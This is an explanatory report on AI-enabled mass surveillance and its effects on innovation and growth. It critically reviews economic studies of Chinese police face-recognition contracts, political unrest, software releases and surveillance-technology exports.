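# AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance and Its Effects on Innovation and Economic Growth

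## What is being asked, and how surveillance could affect growth

AI-enabled mass surveillance means collecting data on most of a population by default and using artificial intelligence to identify, track or assess individuals in it. Governments adopt it for policing, border control, intelligence work and the control of dissent. Researchers disagree about its economic effects. Police footage and contracts can help firms build better software, and a state that prevents riots may give businesses a calmer place to invest. But people who know the state is watching may read less widely, trust fewer colleagues and keep awkward ideas to themselves. The question is whether mass surveillance leaves a country with more or less technology and income than it would otherwise have had.

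### What counts as mass surveillance

Surveillance must meet both parts of the definition to count as mass surveillance. A shop camera whose recordings nobody ever searches collects data by default but doesn't assess anyone. A wiretap on a single suspect is used to assess someone, but it doesn't collect data by default. It is a form of targeted monitoring, which means watching a named person, site, material or service for a stated reason, rather than the population at large.

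Real systems blur the line between targeted and mass surveillance. Flock Safety, an American company, sells police forces roadside cameras that read number plates. An officer who searches the records for one stolen car is doing targeted surveillance. But creating those records was mass surveillance, because the cameras photographed every passing vehicle, whether or not the police had any interest in it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley opens investigation into ‘unprecedented’ scale of Flock surveillance*.

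Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that US agencies buy Americans' location and browsing records in bulk from commercial brokers, and that the Pentagon does not count these purchases as mass domestic surveillance. The definition should include them, because the economic effects depend on how much data the state holds on people and how much they think it holds, and depend little on the legal route used to get it.

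Surveillance often comes with censorship, which blocks or deletes what people publish, and repression, which punishes them for publishing it. Both have effects of their own. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the Chinese authorities responded to the 2022 "White Paper" protests against Covid lockdowns. They traced even protesters who had covered their faces and had never dealt with the police, then visited them at home and warned them against protesting. Someone who stops speaking out after that may be reacting to the surveillance or to the visit, and a study of surveillance has to separate the two effects.

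Visible repression can also fall as surveillance increases. In *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024), MIT economist Martin Beraja says that autocracies "may end up looking less violent" because the technology stops unrest before it happens. A researcher who uses arrests to measure surveillance could therefore mistake an increase for a decrease.

### What AI changes

For a long time the number of watchers limited how many people a state could watch, because somebody had to listen to the tape or read the file. Digital collection alone did not remove that limit. As Ball (2026) recalls in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the US National Security Agency spent billions of dollars on bulk collection but could show Congress only one success, the detection of an $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. The agency had gathered far more than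 it could analyse in real time.

AI is taking over the initial search of camera footage. On the newest cameras from Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer, police can type a description such as a woman in a red hat and get the matching clips, according to a Financial Times investigation described in The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*. American police can run similar searches, and Popa (2026), in *Flock surveillance cameras are spreading across the US*, gives the example of a search for a green sedan with an American flag bumper sticker.

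Language models extend this to text. Older tools joined two databases by a shared identifier, such as a phone number. Just Security notes that a language model can link records by the content and style of somebody's writing, and an analyst can also start from a trait, such as a political view, and ask for everyone in the data who seems to have it.

Flock reports more than 20 billion vehicle scans a month, according to *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. A clerk who checked one scan a second, eight hours a day for twenty days a month, would get through 576,000, so checking every scan once would take about 35,000 clerks.

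Surveillance systems make many mistakes. One Californian police department found that 71% of its Flock alerts were wrong, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office. People also have to act on what the software flags, and Ryan and colleagues judge that combining data across departments and responding in time is at least as hard for Chinese authorities as collecting the data. These failures affect some economic consequences more than others. Firms that train software on police footage need that footage to be real and usable, but citizens can be deterred from sensitive topics just by believing that the system works. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Olvera that security agencies often exaggerate what their systems can do.

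### The present scale

Nobody has a good count of the world's cameras. Comparitech, a consumer technology site, gives 700 million for China, or about 494 per 1,000 people, and around one billion for the world. Laszczak (2025), in *Is China's facial recognition data for sale?*, also puts China's total above 700 million. But the world figure is an estimate for 2021 by the research firm IHS Markit, which projected that only 540 million of those cameras would be in China, according to Chinascope's *626 Million Surveillance Cameras Are All over China*. Dividing 700 million by one billion to get China's share would mix two different estimates.

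Many of China's cameras are old and do little beyond recording. The Decoder reports that local authorities are now fitting millions of them with vision and language models. In Hong Kong, the police switched on facial recognition across their SmartView camera network on 16 November 2026. The police say that officers review whatever the system flags and that the force keeps personal data for no more than six months (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*).

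In the United States, Flock said in the summer of 2026 that it ran more than 120,000 cameras, and its network reaches 49 states. *Flock Wants The Most Detailed Map of Its Surveillance Cameras Taken Offline* (Mazurov, 2026) reported that a security researcher's map, based on the company's own database, showed more than 170,000. The lower figure is probably right. *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (DeFlock The USA, 2026) examined the same data and found 123,638 cameras in service, because the larger total included devices that Flock never built. DeFlock The USA campaigns against the network, so it had no reason to understate the number.

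### Where growth comes from

An economy can grow by adding workers and machines, but each addition contributes less than the last. A baker gains a lot from a second oven but would have no use for a tenth. For income per person to keep rising over generations, people must find better ways to use what they have. Ideas can sustain this growth because many people can use the same one at once, as when many bakeries adopt a better recipe.

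Economists track this with total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. In the textbook version, output is Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour, α is the weight on capital and A is total factor productivity. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, with α at one third. Capital then accounts for about 1.3 percentage points of growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves 1 point for productivity. Because A is a remainder, it reflects measurement errors and better management as well as new technology.

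The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, described two kinds of invention in *The Lever of Riches* (1990). Microinventions are small steps that make an existing technique cheaper or more reliable. Macroinventions are radical new ideas without clear precedent, such as the printing press. In Mokyr's account, most measured productivity gains come from microinventions, but without an occasional macroinvention there is eventually less and less left to improve.

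Surveillance could speed up small improvements while discouraging large inventions. More police footage plausibly helps a firm make face recognition a little better every year. Large inventions depend more on people who pursue ideas their colleagues or government find odd, and surveillance could make them less willing to do so. The first effect would appear in counts of software releases or patents far sooner than the second. The second might hardly affect growth for decades in a country that is still catching up, since it can adopt what others have invented, unlike a country at the technological frontier.

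### Seven channels

Data is the most direct channel. AI firms need examples to train on, and a police force with thousands of cameras holds more images of faces than most firms could gather. If a firm can reuse what it learns on a police contract in a product for shops or banks, one dataset serves both products. Economists call the savings from this kind of sharing economies of scope.

Procurement, meaning government purchases under contract, gives a young firm revenue and a reason to hire engineers, even if the firm never gets any useful data. Economists who study Chinese police contracts have tried to separate this effect from the effect of the data.

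Public order could also raise output, since riots and theft destroy property and put off investors, but this benefit is easy to overstate. Comparitech found little correlation between public cameras and crime across the big cities it studied. However, its crime index comes from surveys of a website's visitors, and correlation alone can't show what crime would have been without the cameras.

Crowding out happens when other activity is lost because its workers, money or computing power have gone elsewhere. For example, an engineer who spends five years on crowd-detection software is not available to work on medical imaging during that time.

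A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear surveillance or punishment. The form that matters most for invention is chilled inquiry, such as when a student skips a search or a scientist stops corresponding with someone abroad.

Trust matters because partners, lenders and colleagues rely on promises that would be expensive to enforce in court. If anyone might be reporting what they hear, people share their plans with fewer others and start fewer ventures together.

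When people hide their opinions, it hurts their rulers too. The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a preference that differs from one's private preference because of social or political pressure. A government might have a file on every engineer in the country and still not learn that a project it favours is failing, because the engineers hide their doubts.

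The gains in this list are easier to observe than the losses. A contract has a date and a value, and the winner's new software is listed in a public register, but there is no record of the search that the student skipped.

### Three comparisons that get mixed up

Arguments about surveillance and growth often mix three comparisons. The first is between autocracies and democracies. These differ in their courts, elections, property rights and censorship as well as their cameras, so we can learn little from China's growth record alone about what its cameras contributed. Surveillance also does not follow regime type very closely. The three most heavily covered cities outside China in Comparitech's ranking are all in India, and Seoul has more cameras per person than Moscow. Such rankings are shaky, though, partly because many of them include private cameras, as ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software*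 points out.

A second comparison is between one country with more surveillance and the same country with less, with its other institutions unchanged. This is closest to the choice a government faces, but it's the hardest to observe for a whole country, because a country can't have both levels of surveillance at the same time.

The third contrasts one industry with the whole economy. Suppose, with invented figures, that police orders add $10 billion to the output of camera and software firms. The engineers those firms hired would have produced $7 billion elsewhere, and greater caution among everybody else reduces output by another $5 billion. The country is then $2 billion poorer, though a study of the industry alone could correctly report a gain.

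### Separating cause from coincidence

Places with more surveillance also differ from places with less in other ways. Olvera reports that countries are more likely to buy surveillance AI after periods of unrest, and unrest hurts business with or without surveillance. Researchers commonly use two methods to separate the effects of surveillance from the effects of these other differences.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one over the same period. Suppose a school starts serving free breakfasts in January, and by spring attendance has risen from 88% to 93%. Some of that rise may be due to the end of flu season. Attendance at a school across town without the breakfasts rose from 89% to 91% over the same months, so the estimated effect of the breakfasts is (93 − 88) − (91 − 89) = 3 percentage points. The method assumes that without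 the breakfasts, attendance at both schools would have risen by the same amount. It also misses any effect shared by both groups. If surveillance makes a whole nation more cautious, it harms towns with and without new cameras, and the subtraction removes the harm they share.

An instrumental variable is an outside source of variation that helps separate cause from correlation. For example, students who attend more revision classes get better marks, but keen students attend more and would have done well anyway. Suppose a bus strike affects half the town, and students on the affected routes attend two fewer classes on average and score three points lower than the others. The strike was unrelated to how keen students were, so each class seems to be worth about 1.5 points. This estimate holds only if the strike affected marks through attendance alone. If the strike also made students late for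 the exam, the estimate is too high.

Research on unrest can use weather in the same way as the bus strike. Rain keeps some protesters at home, which changes how much unrest the local police face, but it has no obvious direct effect on which software they buy. The resulting estimate applies to protests that rain can stop, and police may make different purchases in response to angrier crowds.

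## How police data help firms build commercial AI

A police force with thousands of cameras needs software to search the footage, and the firm it hires usually has to work with that footage. In August 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province, in north-east China, hired an AI firm to build a face recognition system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), which describes this contract, tests whether such police contracts also help firms make products for ordinary customers.

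The firm uses the footage to train an algorithm. A tracking algorithm matches the same face across several cameras, and a detection algorithm matches a face on video to a database of known people. Training either one requires footage of many faces from different angles, which street cameras supply in bulk.

Shops can use much the same software as police. Retailers want to tell new visitors from returning ones, which Yang says in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) is very similar to what a police department might want to do. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists the Chinese firm CloudWalk, whose face recognition software banks use at cash machines, among the firms with links to local government. Megvii, another Chinese firm, sells traffic monitoring as well as software for unlocking phones and approving payments. Fortune (2019) reports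 that Megvii trains the algorithms behind its products with one in-house system.

A firm can benefit from police footage without keeping it. If the law or the contract forbids reusing the video, the firm may still be able to reuse the algorithm it trained on that video. Beraja and colleagues treat reusing the video and reusing the algorithm as equivalent because either one helps the commercial product.

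Both cases can produce economies of scope. Suppose, with invented figures, that a police system costs $10 million to develop and a separate firm without police data would spend $6 million developing a shop system. If one firm can develop both for $13 million, it saves $3 million. In a February 2021 draft, Beraja and colleagues write the general condition as C(Sg, Sc) < C(Sg, 0) + C(0, Sc), where C is cost, Sg is government software and Sc is commercial software.

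### How a police contract could backfire

The saving isn't guaranteed, because a police contract also takes up the firm's time. The published paper describes a firm's output of commercial software, qc, with this production function:

qc = Fc(dg, dp, s, nc; X, C)

Government software, qg, has its own function, Fg, with the same inputs except that ng replaces nc. In both functions, dg is government data and dp is private data. s covers other inputs that both products can share, such as software for managing large datasets. nc and ng are inputs that only one product can use at a time, such as engineers' hours. X stands for the firm's own characteristics and C for features of the contract other than data, such as political connections. The same dg appears in both functions because a video used to train a police algorithm can be used again to train another.

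If two identical firms win contracts that differ only in how much data they bring, the difference in commercial output is:

Δqc/Δdg = ∂Fc/∂dg + (∂Fc/∂dp)(Δdp/Δdg) + (∂Fc/∂s)(Δs/Δdg) + (∂Fc/∂nc)(Δnc/Δdg)

The first term is the direct effect of the data, and the rest are indirect effects. The firm may use less private data now that it has police footage, it may get better at handling large datasets, and it may move engineers from commercial products to police work, which is called crowding out. Suppose the direct effect adds three commercial products, better data handling adds one, and using less private data removes half a product. The firm ends up with two more commercial products if crowding out removes one and a half, but one and a half fewer if crowding out removes five.

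### The comparison

Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms and searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for their names. They found that 1,095 of the firms had won at least one contract. Chinese firms must register new software and major upgrades with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so the researchers used those records to count each firm's releases. People labelled 13,000 software titles by intended customer, and a neural network trained on those labels sorted the rest. A "visual recognition system for smart retail" counted as commercial, but a title with no clear buyer did not.

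The researchers could not see how much footage each firm received, so they used the number of cameras as a stand-in. For each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, they added up the high-resolution cameras that government units had already bought and divided by the population. They classed a police contract as data-rich if the prefecture was above the median on this measure when it awarded the contract, and as data-scarce if it was below. In the appendix to a January 2022 version of their paper, Beraja and colleagues report about 50 times as many cameras per person for data-rich contracts as for data-scarce ones.

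Comparing contract winners with other firms would have mixed up the data with everything else a contract brings, such as money and prestige. The researchers therefore used a triple difference, which adds one more comparison to difference-in-differences. They compared each firm's output before and after its first police contract, removed the trend common to all firms, and then subtracted the rise among data-scarce winners from the rise among data-rich winners. As an equation, this is:

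yᵢₜ = Σₖ β₁ₖ Dₖᵢₜ Richᵢ + Σₖ β₂ₖ Dₖᵢₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + εᵢₜ

yᵢₜ is firm i's running total of commercial releases at date t. Dₖᵢₜ equals 1 when the firm is k half-years from its first contract, and Richᵢ equals 1 if that contract was data-rich. αₜ controls for whatever affects all firms at once, γᵢ controls for lasting differences between firms, and εᵢₜ is noise. The β₁ₖ coefficients measure the extra releases that came with a data-rich contract.

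### Two more products in three years

Three years after the contract, data-scarce winners had released about 5.8 more commercial products than the firm and time effects alone would predict, and data-rich winners about 7.7 more. The difference is 1.9 products (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9), or 20% of what firms had produced before the contract. Data-rich winners also released 2.9 more government products, an increase of 52%. Because both kinds of software increased, crowding out can't have outweighed the benefits of the data.

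Firms whose police contracts came with less data still saw about three quarters of the rise seen by firms whose contracts came with more, so most of the rise had little to do with extra cameras. Revenue from the contracts may have helped, or firms may tend to win police work when they are already about to expand. The study provides much better evidence on the effect of additional data than on the overall effect of a police contract.

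Data-rich winners don't seem to have been pulling ahead before their contracts, which would have made the later gap weak evidence that the data helped. The gap in commercial releases was 0.6 of a product higher two years before the contract, and 0.4 higher one year before, than it was six months before. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero, and if anything, both suggest that data-rich winners were falling slightly behind.

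### Rival explanations

Data-rich contracts went to stronger firms. On average, these firms were two and a half years older than firms whose contracts offered less data, had $35 million in capital rather than $20 million, and had released 27 software products before the contract rather than 21. The firm effects remove lasting differences like these. Beraja and colleagues also allowed older, richer and more productive firms to follow a different path over time, and the estimate hardly changed.

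Prefectures with many cameras may also offer richer customers, bigger contracts or different tasks. The researchers controlled for local income per head, the contract's value and how its wording compared with that of non-police contracts. To test whether prestige explained the result, they looked only at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary. To test for political connections, they dropped contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, and then contracts in a firm's home province. The effect remained each time. Across the checks in the February 2021 draft, the three-year estimate ranges from about 1.4 products, after excluding contracts from ambiguous agencies, to about 3.3, after changing a setting in the neural network.

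One of the paper's arguments against selection is weaker than it looks because its figures for firms' capital conflict. The researchers repeated the analysis, counting all police contracts as data-rich and contracts from other agencies, such as schools, as data-scarce, and again found a positive effect. They say this counts against selection because police contracts attract better-capitalised firms, while camera-heavy prefectures attract less well-capitalised ones. A footnote gives capital of $13 million for the camera-heavy group and $61 million for the other, but the paper's summary table gives $35 million and $20 million. If the table is right, stronger firms went to the data-rich side under both definitions, and selection could have inflated both estimates.

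The researchers also tried to separate the direct effect of data from the indirect ones. Firms that won data-rich contracts released more software for storing and moving data, so they probably learned to handle large datasets. But the commercial effect barely changed when the researchers controlled for how much of this software each firm had made before the contract. They take this as evidence of an important direct effect, but it is suggestive at best, since a firm's past output of such software is a rough guide to how much it would learn from its next contract.

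### Bombardini's doubts

In *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, the economist Matilde Bombardini praises the data collection in a draft of the study but questions several parts of the draft. In her hypothetical example, Harbin has 10.6 million people and 100,000 cameras, while Daqing has 2.9 million people and 50,000 cameras. Daqing would count as richer in data because it has more cameras per head, yet Harbin's cameras would surely record more faces. She had expected the researchers to multiply cameras by population instead, perhaps adjusting for the area covered.

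The published paper justifies using cameras per head by arguing that algorithms learn from repeated images of the same face. It also repeats the analysis with the total number of cameras, which would put Harbin ahead, and the result holds. This answers most of the objection, although the paper does not report results using her preferred measure.

Bombardini also thought the effect very large. She read it as about one extra release on an average of ten, and equated that to a 10% subsidy if output rises in proportion to inputs. Her figure matches the published one-year estimate, but the three-year estimate is about twice as large. Firms should compete for data that valuable, and the researchers did find more bidders for contracts in places with many cameras. They also found lower bids there, but that evidence is weak, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the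 time.

*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) also describes surveillance data as a subsidy to Chinese firms. It adds that institutional and technical obstacles still hinder data sharing between government and firms in other sectors, so the face recognition result may not apply there.

The timing also puzzled Bombardini, because commercial releases rose as soon as government releases did, and one would expect a product for shops to take longer. Yang speculated in Harvard Magazine that a firm can apply the same algorithm in several places at once, so it doesn't have to choose between customers. Bombardini suggested a sharper test of the mechanism, which was to check whether the effect is smaller for firms that already have plenty of data, but the published paper doesn't include one.

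Bombardini's most serious doubt is that police in camera-heavy prefectures may be better at spotting firms that are about to grow. The lack of an earlier trend doesn't rule this out, because such firms may look ordinary until they grow. Controls for age, capital and past output don't rule it out either, and Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly control for unobserved differences that change over time. Their finding about bidders slightly strengthens the worry, since an agency with more bidders has more firms to choose from. Bombardini also asked for comparisons within the same province at the same date, to rule out poorer provinces catching up, but the published paper does not report them.

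So the estimate could be too high, and one study is a weak basis for a precise figure. Beraja and colleagues have made their data and code public, but no independent team seems to have published a re-analysis. When Brodeur and colleagues (2026) re-analysed a large set of published papers, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction.

### What a count of releases measures

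The register covers software well. Beraja and colleagues checked their records against Megvii's share prospectus and found all 103 releases it listed. They also found that firms with more releases had higher market values, though large firms would tend to have both.

Each release counts once, whether it is a small phone app or a major advance in face recognition. The researchers repeated the analysis with only first versions and whole-number upgrades and got nearly the same estimate, so minor updates don't explain the result. But the count doesn't measure how good a product is or how many people use it.

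Products counted as commercial are not always AI either. The words most typical of commercial titles in the January 2022 appendix include "app", "iOS" and "mobile game". In the February 2021 draft, firms that won police contracts had earlier released an average of 9.4 commercial products, but only about 5.6 products for any customer that the neural network classed as AI. The commercial count therefore seems to include a good deal of ordinary software. Releases of face recognition for video, which needs the most data, also rose more after data-rich contracts. This increase is better evidence that the footage mattered, but it includes products for government buyers.

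The neural network identified the right customer only 72% of the time. If it labelled some police products as commercial, a rise in police work would raise both counts at once, which might explain part of the timing that puzzled Bombardini. However, the effect remained under stricter labelling, and the researchers say they used a conservative method for labelling products as commercial.

Firms can also register more software without inventing more. China's separate register of software copyrights grew by 85% in 2017, and Beijing Review (2017) attributes part of the surge to the end of the registration fee that April. A nationwide surge like this would not bias the study, because the study compares firms at the same date. The results would be biased only if data-rich winners' willingness to register their software rose more than that of data-scarce winners.

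The researchers had no profit figures, so they could not tell how much the two extra products earned. Megvii had released a lot of software by 2019, but The Irish Times' *Megvii Tech eyes Hong Kong IPO valued at $1bn* reports that 73% of its revenue in the first half of that year came from public safety and traffic products for government agencies and other clients.

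## How political unrest led to AI purchases, new software and exports

Police forces buy surveillance software for many reasons, including traffic control and ordinary crime. When they buy it to prevent protests, spending on repression helps fund innovation, and the new software may make the next protest easier to prevent. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this happens in China. It reuses the records of contracts and firms from the earlier study of data-rich police contracts, which three of the four researchers also wrote.

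Unrest leads police to buy AI, which reduces later unrest. The firms that win the contracts release more software, some of it for ordinary customers.

The researchers counted unrest with GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events from news reports worldwide. They report 9,267 events in China from 2014 to 2020, including protests, demands (such as for a policy change) and threats (such as of a boycott). Only about a quarter were protests, so "unrest" often means a spoken or written demand or threat. The total is uncertain because the averages in the paper's summary table imply nearly 20,000 events.

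### From unrest to police purchases

Beraja and colleagues compared each prefecture with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole country. When a prefecture had 18 more unrest events in a quarter (one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the counts vary), police AI contracts rose by about 0.7 in the next quarter, on an average of 1.7. That is a rise of about 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.11 to 0.28). The average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter, so 18 more would be a very large increase.

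The timing suggests that police were reacting to events. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then declined. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers and assigned a larger share of new hires to desk jobs. These staffing changes suggest that departments weren't buying AI only to look modern, since that would have given them little reason to reorganise.

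Fast-growing cities might have both more unrest and more money for software. Controlling for local income, population and government revenue barely changed the estimate. Other differences between cities could remain, so the researchers also used weather as an instrumental variable.

### What the weather adds

They took 18 weather measures, from rain to visibility, and combined them with one another and with whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day. They then used a statistical method called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The most important was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere. When they used only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the effect on AI purchases was about 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice the first estimate.

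Beraja and colleagues suggest two reasons for the larger figure. Errors in counting unrest may pull the ordinary estimate towards zero, and weather may cause the most unrest in prefectures that own little AI and so have more left to buy. Chance may also have played a part. The method splits the data at random, and a number called a seed fixes the split. The researchers used seed one throughout, but they report in a footnote that the median estimate across the first 100 seeds was 0.24. The published figure is more than 50% higher than that median, and using the median would remove most of the gap between the two methods' estimates. Simpler sets of weather variables and other estimation methods also gave positive effects, all between about 0.20 and 0.38.

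A weather instrument works only if weather affects police purchases through unrest alone. Mellon argues in *Rain, rain, go away* that studies have used weather to stand in for so many different causes that all of them should be suspect. In China, a storm might also affect police purchases by breaking cameras or reducing tax revenue. Weather by itself did not predict AI purchases, which partly answers this concern. But it didn't strongly predict local unrest either, so the method depends heavily on unrest elsewhere. If prefectures with frequent thunder tend to buy more software whenever the whole country is tense, the method would wrongly attribute those purchases to local unrest.

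Neighbouring places also share weather. In simulations, *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) found that when nearby places have similar rainfall and similar trends, standard tests can detect a nonexistent effect up to 99% of the time. Beraja and colleagues matched 344 prefectures to only 260 weather stations, which gave many prefectures identical weather data, but they calculated their margins of error as if the prefectures were independent. The real uncertainty is probably larger than the published figures. The timing of the purchases is better evidence for this link than the weather.

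### Whether the software reduced unrest

Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually brings unrest had less effect where police already owned more AI. Leaving out the controls, their equation is:

Uᵢₜ = β₁Sᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₂Wᵢₜ + β₃(Wᵢₜ × Sᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

Uᵢₜ is unrest in prefecture i in quarter t, Wᵢₜ is how conducive the weather was to unrest, and Sᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the stock of AI that police had bought by the previous quarter. All three are in standard deviations from their averages. The effect of weather on unrest is β₂ + β₃Sᵢ,ₜ₋₁. The researchers estimated β₂ at about 0.92 and β₃ at about −0.23. Weather one standard deviation more conducive to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations where the stock of AI was average, but by 0.69, about a quarter less, where the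 stock was one standard deviation higher.

This estimate is much less certain than the one for purchases. With only local income controlled for, it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With all the controls, it is significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.51, so the true reduction could be anywhere from trivial to more than half.

The result is stronger for AI and cameras together. Beraja and colleagues say that a one-standard-deviation increase in the two combined cut the weather effect in half, though their coefficients imply a reduction of slightly over 60%. This estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level in every version, while cameras without AI had no such effect.

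However, in average weather, prefectures with more of both had about 0.25 standard deviations more unrest. The reduction outweighs this difference only when the weather is at least 0.4 standard deviations more conducive to unrest than average. Police buying equipment in places where unrest was already rising could explain the pattern. Even so, the study shows only that unrest became less sensitive to the weather, not that total unrest fell.

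Some other explanations look unlikely. General enthusiasm for technology probably isn't the cause, because AI bought by public bodies such as schools and hospitals had no clear effect on unrest. Past unrest did not change the effect of weather, and controlling for police hiring made almost no difference.

Measuring unrest from news reports is a bigger worry for this link than for the first. If journalists were half as likely to report an incident in heavily watched cities as elsewhere, conducive weather would seem to cause half as much unrest there, even if the real amount were the same. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest and that the study's counts are close to those from Radio Free Asia. They also found similar effects for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. These answers are reasonable, but none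 directly tests whether reporting fell after police bought AI.

The study also cannot distinguish people whom police stopped from protesting from those who were too afraid to turn up. The difference matters for growth because people who are afraid to protest may also avoid other lawful activity. Beraja and colleagues did not estimate what less unrest was worth to local businesses.

### New software after a contract

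For the third link, the researchers looked at a firm's first police contract when it came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They call these contracts politically motivated but acknowledge that they cannot observe the motive. The label may also be too broad, because a few prefectures had far more unrest than the rest, so one or two events might have been enough to put a quarter above the median.

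Two years after winning such a contract, firms had released about 10.7 more products than otherwise expected, an increase of 48.6% (95% confidence interval about 3.5 to 17.9 products). About 5.1 of these were commercial, 3.5 were for government, and the rest had no clear customer. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before they won. When the researchers used weather to predict which quarters would have unrest, the increase was 9.3 products, including 3.7 commercial ones. The commercial and government figures, unlike the totals, depend on the same error-prone neural network as in the earlier study.

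Firms also produced more products after police contracts than after contracts from other agencies in equally restless places, by 9.8 in total and 5.5 for commercial products. After controls for the size of the firm and the contract, these differences fell to 4.0 and 2.0, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates based on predicted unrest were more robust, at 4.1 and 1.6. Beraja and colleagues argue that controlling for a contract's value removes part of the effect they want to measure, because money is one way a contract helps a firm. That is a fair point, but the drop also means that much of the advantage may come from police contracts being bigger or going to bigger firms.

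Firms that won police contracts after quarters of unrest produced at least as much commercial software as firms that won them after calm quarters, so the political motive didn't seem to distract them from ordinary customers. But firms also gained from police contracts in calm places, so repression mattered by creating more contracts. Contracts issued for any other reason might have helped firms about as much.

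The evidence on exports is thin. A politically motivated police contract made a firm 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than a contract from another agency did, which the researchers describe as a tripling. Yet only 1% of the firms with such contracts exported between 2014 and 2021, or about a dozen firms at most. The estimated rise can exceed three points only because the calculation gives extra weight to firms with many subsidiaries, so a few large groups probably account for most of it. The list of export deals also started from a bibliography on surveillance sales to governments, and selling to another country's police is weak evidence that a firm could compete for ordinary customers abroad.

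### What happened to other firms

Contract winners might have gained by taking engineers or customers from their rivals. To test this, Beraja and colleagues checked three groups of firms that never won a contract. The table shows how each group's releases changed over two years.

| Firms without contracts | All software | Commercial software |
|---|---|---|
| Based where unrest occurred | +24.0 | +9.8 |
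| Based in the same prefecture as a contract winner | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Owned by the same parent as a contract winner | −0.5 | +1.4 |

The first result is hard to explain as a spillover, because firms without a contract gained more than twice as much as firms that won one. Perhaps unrest was more common in booming cities, where software firms were expanding anyway.

The second estimate is the most informative. Its 95% confidence interval extends only about 0.14 of a product either side of zero, so local rivals neither gained nor lost much. However, contract winners usually weren't based in the prefecture that hired them, which suggests that firms compete nationally. If winners took business from rivals across the country, a local comparison would miss those losses.

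The third result is ambiguous. Sister companies released more commercial software, but their total output did not rise, so they must have released about 1.8 fewer products with no clear customer. These companies may have just switched from one kind of software to another. Beraja and colleagues conclude that the overall effect on AI innovation was probably positive, but acknowledge that their tests are not conclusive. They studied only face recognition firms, so they could not tell whether the extra software came at the expense of other kinds of AI or other industries.

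### How strong the loop is

Multiplying the first and third links gives a rough estimate of how much software a wave of unrest produces. Eighteen extra events are associated with 0.7 of an extra police contract. Only about one police contract in twenty is a firm's first, and a first contract is followed by about 10.7 extra products. That comes to roughly a third of a product per wave, or two thirds with the larger weather estimate. This estimate assumes that the extra contracts include the usual share of first contracts, and it leaves out any gain for firms that already had a police contract. Still, unrest seems to account for only a small part of the industry's growth.

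Beraja and colleagues do not claim that repression is the main source of China's AI innovation, or that AI is the main reason for the country's political stability. They describe the new products as generally microinventions, Mokyr's term for small improvements to existing techniques. They also warn that other problems of autocracy, such as the risk that the state seizes a successful firm, could offset the loop.

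The loop can sustain itself only if the software that firms develop after winning contracts also makes police better at preventing unrest. The study doesn't test this. For the second link, it measures how many AI contracts police had signed, not how good the software was.

The evidence is also dated. The contract data end in 2019 and the unrest data in 2020, before the White Paper protests and before police began searching footage with language models. Newer software might be better at suppressing protest, or police might already have bought most of what they need. The data are public, so others can check the estimates.

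### Who sells surveillance AI and who buys it

A firm that learns to serve police at home can look for similar customers abroad. Beraja, Kao and the same two colleagues collected announcements of international face recognition deals from 2008 to 2021 for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. The paper's 2025 version covers 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. It is still a working paper, and Kao reports that the *American Economic Review* has invited the team to resubmit it.

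China made 250 of these deals and the United States 215, but most deals had sellers from other countries. China also sold more widely, reaching 83 of the world's 100 largest economies, compared with 57 for the United States.

Beraja and colleagues say that China has a comparative advantage in surveillance AI, meaning that it does better in this field than its other exports would suggest. They compared AI deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. Relative to other exporters, China's chance of selling to a given country was 47 percentage points higher for surveillance AI than for the other technologies. The exact figure is doubtful because the data on AI deals come from announcements, while the data on other technologies come from customs records. American firms might also not announce their sales to autocracies, but leaving out the United States gave very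 similar results.

Mature democracies averaged 18 deals each to buy this technology, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies, which the study groups together using a standard rating of political institutions. China, unlike the United States, made more deals per country with autocracies and weak democracies than with mature democracies. Autocracies and weak democracies averaged 2.2 deals with China and 0.8 with the United States, while mature democracies averaged 1.6 with China and 2.4 with the United States.

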